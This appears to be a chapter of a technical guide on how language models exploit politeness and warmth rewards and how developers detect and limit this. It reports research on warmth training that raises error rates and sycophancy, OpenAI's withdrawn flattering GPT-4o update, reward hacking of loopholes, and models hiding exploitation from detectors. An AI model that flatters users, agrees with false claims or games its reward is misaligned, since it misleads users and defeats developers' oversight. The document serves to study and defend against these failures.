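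Human ratings may be able to predict the start of such a curve before any training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the gain in human ratings at a KL divergence of K as

gain ≈ A√K + BK

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve above. A is the product of √2, the correlation between the proxy and human ratings, and the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the first term predicts a gain of about 0.22 standard deviations at 0.1 nats. B depends largely on the quality of texts with extreme proxy scores. Two classifiers with the same correlation can therefore have different curves, which is another reason not to rely on the correlation of 0.827 that Niu and Bansal reported.

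On four sets of rated summaries, translations and stories, including B reduced the average prediction error by 6% to 34%. The method needs at least two ratings per text, and the Stanford corpus has five, so a developer could try it on politeness. But Choi and colleagues checked the forecast only up to a distance of 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 can reach 0.19. When they trained a small model with DPO, the gain measured by a second reward model was about half of what ideal optimisation would have achieved at the same distance. A developer can use the forecast to decide whether a classifier is worth optimising at all, but not to find the point where further optimisation starts to make the text worse.

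## How training for warmth affects accuracy and honesty

A style score can be accurate and still reward bad replies, because it doesn't measure whether they are true. Suppose a user who is feeling low says that the Earth is flat. A reply that offers sympathy and agrees is warm, so a classifier is correct to give it a high warmth score. A better classifier would help with gibberish or misplaced apologies, but not with this problem.

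### Warm rewrites of the same answers

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether a warmer manner makes models less accurate. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers took 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT from ShareGPT, a public collection, and balanced them across six kinds of request, including factual questions, advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound warmer, and told it to preserve their exact meaning, content and factual accuracy.

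The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites. Even if all 50 were faithful, about 6% of the full set could still have changed the content.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They measured warmth with a score that compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to questions with known answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements.

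| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases. After adjusting for model and task, the average rise was 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

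The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) reports that most models reject the myth that coughing prevents a heart attack, but one trained for warmth called coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks or a false belief to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

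| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, and in the comparison involving false beliefs, the gap on unaltered questions is 6.8 points. The original models also made more errors when users stated a false belief, but the increase was larger for the warm models. A test with only neutral questions would miss much of this effect.

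The models learned to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised training, with no reward or classifier to exploit, so reinforcement learning can't have caused their loss of accuracy. Label conditioning also trains by imitation, so a model that learns a "warm" label from warm replies might become less accurate whenever a user requests warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test labels, and a model that also trained on neutral replies might lose accuracy only in the warm setting.

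Prompting three of the original models with the same warmth instructions reduced their accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did. The loss still reached 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated false beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to be kind, so warm language and accommodation may occur together in the text models learn from. Alternatively, raters may have favoured warmth over correctness in earlier preference training. In either case, training a model on warm phrasing could also make it more accommodating, even if the new examples contain no errors.

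### Warmth or retraining?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The preprint's cold training did not include GPT-4o. Error rates after cold training ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions.

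Warm replies were shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, but length explains little of the rise in errors. Adjusting for it only reduced the rise from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the proper control is a model trained on the same data with its tone unchanged. They rebuilt the ShareGPT collection with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

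| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between ShareGPT's long conversations and the tests' short questions.

This is good evidence that retraining a small model on ShareGPT can reduce accuracy regardless of tone. It doesn't explain why cold training left three larger models almost unharmed while warm training made them worse. The questions used for the table also contained no false beliefs from users, the condition in which Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest gaps. Shi and colleagues separately tested agreement with users, but the three models they tested resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time before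 any training, so their scores could not fall much further.

Shi and colleagues' results on honesty support part of the original claim. They used the MASK test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states when asked neutrally. They compared uniform warmth with a tone that depended on the request, such as firm for corrections and warm for emotional support, using ShareGPT and a smaller dataset closer to the test questions. Uniform warmth gave lower honesty scores for all three models on both datasets, averaging 55% against 70% with ShareGPT and 35% against 52% with the smaller dataset. The firm replies may also have contained clearer corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate tone, but it suggests that developers should avoid rewarding warmth equally on every request.

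Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, using a reward for empathy with added terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. This is close to a direct test of a warmth reward, but it was a single run.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. OpenAI first attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, then gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

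OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

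Two changes can together make training favour flattery even if neither would do so alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest criticism of a business plan earns 0.3 more reward than flattery, and that each change shifts the comparison by 0.2 towards flattery. Honest criticism still earns 0.1 more after either change alone, but flattery earns 0.1 more after both.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal it had used to train it.

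OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems of personality, deception or reliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, add an optional trial phase for some releases, and base feedback more on long-term satisfaction.

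### What users reward

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from posters the community had judged to be at fault. The models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, including lying and forging a signature.

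The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either endorsed or challenged their behaviour. Those it endorsed were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those it challenged. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

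The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may reflect people disliking disapproval rather than liking flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026) included an ordinary assistant for comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three versions had system prompts (objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic), and the ordinary one had no special prompt. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

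In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary one on 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. Training on approval ratings like these would therefore discourage the most reliable version but not the least reliable one. The ratings and accuracy scores come from different tasks, though, so people might react differently to an assistant that is plainly wrong.

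A reward model trained on approval ratings could predict approval perfectly and still teach a model to agree too often. More ratings of the same kind would only improve its predictions of approval. Long-term feedback would help only if people eventually noticed the harm, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

### Politeness, warmth and agreement

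Politeness, warmth and agreement are different things, so none of this establishes that politeness makes a model less accurate. Politeness softens a possible offence, warmth conveys friendliness and good intentions, and agreement endorses what the user believes or did. If a user says the Earth is flat, the reply "I'm afraid that is incorrect, sir" is polite without being warm or agreeing. "Oh, my friend, no, it's round!" is warm but disagrees, and "Yes, it's flat" agrees without much warmth or courtesy.

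In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 participants read replies that either endorsed or criticised a person's behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement made participants feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, whichever style they read. Style had no significant effect on either outcome, or on how participants rated the quality of the replies.

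Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated related behaviours inside language models. They studied agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activity h over examples with and without it, and took the difference:

w = average h with the behaviour − average h without it

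Adding a multiple of w to the activity during generation made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer, with little effect on the other two. This held in three models, tested mostly on arithmetic and simple facts. A developer could therefore reduce a model's flattery with little effect on how often it accepts false claims. But the experiment deliberately changed one behaviour at a time, whereas training on warm replies may change several at once.

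Shi and colleagues provide the best comparison of politeness with warmth. They tested system prompts of increasing warmth on two models without retraining them. The last prompt in the table comes from the original warmth study.

| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulQA | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no pleasantries | 82.0% | 75.6% | 74.3% | 55.0% |
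| Polite and approachable | 82.7% | 76.2% | 74.4% | 56.0% |
| Warm and caring | 82.3% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 53.0% |
| Emotional connection above all | 81.1% | 74.4% | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| Like the user's closest friend | 80.9% | 73.2% | 57.9% | 42.6% |

Politeness did not measurably lower scores on these tests, but strong warmth greatly lowered the weaker model's scores. On a mathematics test, the polite prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 2 points but raised Llama's by 5. Unlike the closest-friend prompt, the polite prompt also included an instruction to keep answers accurate, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

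None of these studies trained a model for politeness alone and then measured its accuracy. Even if politeness is harmless, a politeness classifier may not distinguish it from agreement. Niu and Bansal's classifier, which gave lower scores to bad news, may also give lower scores to courteous corrections. Suppose it scores "I'm afraid that isn't right" at 0.4 and "You're quite right" at 0.9. With the baseline of 0.5, training would discourage the correction and reinforce the agreement, even when the user was wrong.

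## Preventing and detecting exploitation in a training run

Suppose a company wants a more polite customer-service model and has a classifier that passed the acceptance test described earlier. The model can still start exploiting the classifier during training, so the company needs checks before, during and after the run. Most of the evidence for these checks comes from reward models for general helpfulness, and applying it to politeness is an inference.

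### Before training

The developer first trains a second politeness classifier and keeps it out of the reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested this idea by splitting human comparisons of replies in half and training a reward model on each half. The researchers then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed closely at first but later diverged, with the held-back model giving the lower score.

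The researchers warn that both models may share the same errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *Helping or Herding?*. When one reward model picked the best of several replies, other reward models built on the same pretrained network overrated its choices, while those built on separately pretrained networks scored them significantly lower. A larger evaluator trained on the same human preferences as the reward models also revealed less exploitation than PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them.

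The held-back classifier should therefore use a different base network and be trained on different ratings. If the training classifier learned from the Stanford requests, the held-back one could learn from the work emails that Pei and Jurgens collected. The developer would need to balance those emails for length, since the more polite ones were longer.

Next, the developer sets a KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference model that the run may reach. A short pilot run helps here, because the Anthropic researchers found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence:

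gain in training score ≈ a√KL

Near the starting point, a small change in the policy's probabilities changes the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. If a pilot run gains 0.12 in reward at 1 nat of divergence, a gain of 0.24 should therefore take about 4 nats. This relationship applies only to the training score, so the KL budget is a fallback safeguard and can't guarantee quality. A KL penalty can help enforce the budget, though Gao and colleagues found that it helped little more than stopping training early.

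The developer also adds a reward for relevance, computed from both the customer's question and the reply. Early in the Anthropic project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimised harmlessness, which is easier to learn than helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. Politeness is probably easier to learn than solving a customer's problem, so a politeness reward could cause a similar imbalance.

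The company should test factual accuracy separately from the reward. Anthropic's reward models scored a subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. Rewarding factuality directly can also backfire. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it led a summarising model to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. For the test, the company should set aside questions with known answers, including some in which the customer states a false belief, and record the reference model's accuracy on them.

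### During training

At regular checkpoints, the policy answers the same set of questions, and a program logs both classifiers' scores, the KL divergence and some simple statistics about the text. This log is invented:

| Step | KL (nats) | Training score | Held-back score | Words per reply | Replies with the commonest three-word opening | Replies containing "sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
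| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 41 | 3% | 4% |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 42 | 3% | 6% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 43 | 4% | 9% |
| 600 | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 46 | 7% | 17% |
| 800 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 52 | 15% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 61 | 29% | 58% |
| 1,200 | 8.0 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 73 | 46% | 81% |

The training score rises at every checkpoint, so a developer who watched only that score would release the version from step 1,200. The held-back score peaks at step 600 and then falls almost to its starting value. By the end, four replies in five contain "sorry", and nearly half begin with the same three words.

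At step 400, the held-back score has gained 0.09 and the training score 0.12. A gap this small is normal, because the held-back classifier doesn't make all the same mistakes as the training classifier. The developer should worry when the training score keeps rising and the held-back score doesn't.

Scores can also change by chance. If each checkpoint uses 500 replies and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.02. The drop of 0.01 at step 800 could easily be noise, but the drop of 0.05 from the peak by step 1,000 probably isn't. A reasonable rule is to stop when the held-back score has failed to rise at two checkpoints in a row while the training score has kept rising. Under this rule, the developer stops the run at step 1,000 and goes back to the step 600 checkpoint. A KL budget of 4 nats would have ended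 the run slightly sooner.

The word counts give an earlier warning, because "sorry" almost doubles between steps 400 and 600, while the held-back score is still rising. Such counts can also expose an exploit that fools both classifiers. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them. In a separate experiment, summaries doubled in length.

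Nobody can predict every word the model might overuse, so the program should compare how often each word appears in the model's replies and in the reference model's, then list the largest increases. The developer can then check whether replies with a suspicious word earn more reward than similar replies without it, as OpenAI did with "goblin". Someone should also read a few dozen replies at each checkpoint, particularly those with the highest training scores.

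Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) caution in *SimHack* that models can learn to hide exploitation from a detector that forms part of the reward. This could happen if the held-back score or a penalty for "sorry" were added to the reward. Adding the held-back score would also stop it from being an independent measure.

### Relabelling and retraining

After stopping the run, the developer has people rate replies from the current policy and retrains the training classifier on some of the ratings. The rated replies should include a random sample, the highest scorers, and those on which the training and held-back classifiers disagree most. Some of the new ratings should be used to update the held-back classifier, which would otherwise have no training examples of the policy's new style, but no rating should be used for both classifiers.

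Anthropic's experiments support relabelling. The researchers repeatedly collected human comparisons of their latest policies' replies, added them to the older data, and trained new reward models and policies. They also trained one policy using only the original comparisons and another using an equally large mixture of old and new ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more data. Because training makes replies less varied, they collected comparisons from several saved versions of the policy at once.

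A developer can repeat this process, but the returns diminish. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds on general instructions, using a large reward model in place of human raters. The best method pooled the labels from every round and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

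Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. Once a policy trained this way had overoptimised, its average score from the large reward model stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. In the invented example, the company should therefore restart from the reference model rather than try to train the apologies out of the step-1,200 version.

### After training

The company uses human ratings to decide whether to release the new model. In the Anthropic study, crowdworkers compared checkpoints of the policy, and their preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions. The company should have people rate replies from the reference model and from two or three promising checkpoints, in random order and without telling the raters which model wrote each reply.

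One group of raters should judge politeness, and a separate group should judge relevance and correctness. If the same people judged both, a pleasant tone might influence their view of the content. A single overall rating could also hide a loss of quality like the one seen with Niu and Bansal's ten stock sentences.

Small drops in the average rating take many ratings to detect. If ratings on a five-point scale are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point drop requires about 1,600 ratings per version. Niu and Bansal had 600 per system. Raters should also see twenty replies from the same version together, since an apology that seems fine once may be irritating the twentieth time.

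Finally, the company tests the model on tasks where nobody asked for politeness. A customer-service model's apologies could spread to such tasks, much as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality. The company might ask the model to translate a contract, comment some code, answer in one word or write a villain's threat. It then compares the replies with the reference model's, counting the words that increased most during training.

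### Ensembles

Besides monitoring the run, a developer can make the reward harder to exploit. Researchers have tested several technical defences, but the main experiments used other kinds of reward:

| Defence | Main test material | Tested with a policy in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | General instructions, helpfulness, summaries | Yes |
| Information-theoretic reward modelling | Helpfulness, harmlessness, summaries | Yes |
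| Reward-head editing | Pairs of sound and flawed answers, some with polished writing that hides errors | No |
| Constrained updates | Mathematics | Yes |
| Forecasting exploitation | Programming | Yes |

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three rewards: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

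reward = mean − c × variance

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that five politeness classifiers score two replies:

| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous answer | 0.75, 0.78, 0.72, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Six thank-yous and no answer | 0.95, 0.93, 0.40, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The thank-yous have the higher average score, but the courteous answer has the higher minimum. With the disagreement penalty, the winner depends on c. At c = 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues when they selected among finished replies, the thank-yous still win by 0.80 to 0.75. The penalty is small because the variance of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. For the courteous answer to win here, c would have to be at least 1.6.

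Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. With PPO, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalising disagreement among them reduced overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

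Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models that shared a pretrained network with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Among the largest reward models, each single model or ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, and a still larger model compared that choice with an ordinary summary. The single models' choices won 85.3% of comparisons on average, against 87.3% for the ensemble with a shared network and 90% for the ensemble with separate networks.

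Even the more diverse ensembles didn't prevent the lists and the overlong summaries, because all the members rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members give usefully different scores to borderline cases but can make the same mistake on text far from their training data. Optimisation tends to push the policy towards such text.

Adding more members can't remove a shared mistake. Suppose each classifier's error consists of a shared part b and an independent random part with variance σ². The average of k classifiers then has an expected squared error of

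b² + σ²/k

Suppose the classifiers share a bias of b = 0.1 and their independent errors have a standard deviation of σ = 0.2. The expected squared error is then 0.05 for one classifier and 0.018 for the average of five, and adding more classifiers cannot bring it below 0.01. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for the trained policy. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one favoured by the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

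This also limits what a held-back classifier can detect. Five classifiers trained on the Stanford corpus would all lack examples of direct answers and reflect the views of raters in the United States. A held-back classifier trained on emails would avoid some of these gaps, but it too would learn mainly from American raters. If neither classifier received the customer's message, both could give a high score to a compliment meant for the wrong person. The held-back score would then rise along with the training score, and only the text statistics or human raters could reveal the problem.

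Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version that needs less, using one network with three separate output layers, and it reduced overoptimisation compared with an ordinary reward model. But because the output layers share a network, they probably share many mistakes.

### Changing the reward model

Another approach is to build a reward model that ignores irrelevant features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each reply into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the compressed version for predicting human preferences and penalises it for keeping other information about the reply. If length doesn't help predict which reply people prefer, training pushes the model to discard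 it. A feature such as "sorry" may survive, because it helps predict politeness ratings.

The compressed version, s, also helps to detect exploitation. Miao and colleagues measured how far each reply lies from those of the model before reinforcement learning:

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the earlier replies and Σ describes how their features vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. D was consistently much larger for replies that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward than for normal ones. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of D from the reward and tracked the share of replies that were outliers as a warning sign.

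The InfoRM paper trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the results. With Llama 2, on questions about helpfulness, InfoRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 13.9% and tied the rest. InfoRM also beat an ensemble that averaged its members' scores, by 49.2% to 15.3%.

Some exploitation remained on harmlessness prompts. With Llama 3, InfoRM alone lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by 25.1% to 27.3%, but won by 42.1% to 18.8% with the distance penalty added. For politeness, the distance could be misleading if the reference model is rarely polite, since a genuinely polite reply might also be an outlier.

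A developer can also edit a finished reward model. Many reward models compute their score as w·h, where h is a list of numbers describing the reply and w gives each number a weight. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected pairs of sound and flawed answers and picked out those where the model preferred the flawed one. The average difference in h between the flawed and sound answers gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. With one such direction, the edit is

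w_new = w − α(w·v)v

where α sets its strength. The method needs only a small set of examples and no retraining.

The edit can remove real politeness along with the flaw. Suppose w gives courtesy a weight of 1 and needless thanks a weight of 0.6. If the flawed replies contain more of both, so that v = (0.6, 0.8), an edit with α = 1 changes the weights to about 0.35 and −0.26. The model now penalises needless thanks, but its weight on courtesy has also fallen by almost two-thirds.

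Liu and colleagues tested their edits on eight reward models. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the sound answer, rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw they targeted, but fell on other kinds for three of the eight models. The pairs most relevant to politeness, in which polished writing hides an error, weren't among the targets. Accuracy on those pairs fell for four models and by about one percentage point on average. The researchers didn't use the edited models to train a policy.

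### Constraining updates and forecasting exploitation

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how training can change the policy. They first train it briefly on clean examples and identify the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they discard the part of each update outside those directions.

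A preliminary study trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's true score, measured without the loophole, fell to zero after two passes through the data. When training was limited to one, five or ten permitted directions, the score stayed between 0.51 and 0.53. A politeness run could use courteous human replies as the clean examples. But needless apologies might lie in nearly the same direction as appropriate ones, and the constraint would then do little to prevent them.

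SimHack, a simulator by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, forecasts exploitation before the main run. It gives each training prompt probabilities that the model will answer correctly, exploit a loophole or do something else. The simulator uses a few smaller runs to estimate how a reward for one answer changes these probabilities for every prompt. It then simulates a planned run many times to predict when at least half of the answers will exploit the loophole.

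The SimHack simulator used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to forecast when exploitation would take over in eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Its forecast of the median step was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. Four training prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed exploitation by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Sampling more answers per prompt could bring exploitation forward, presumably because the model found the loophole sooner.

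The initial rate of exploitation didn't determine when exploitation took over, so a developer can't judge the risk of a politeness run just by counting needless apologies beforehand. SimHack requires a reliable way to label every answer as exploitative or not. A program can often do this for code, but a politeness run would need a detector that distinguishes needless apologies from appropriate ones. The forecast would also cover only the exploits that the detector recognises.
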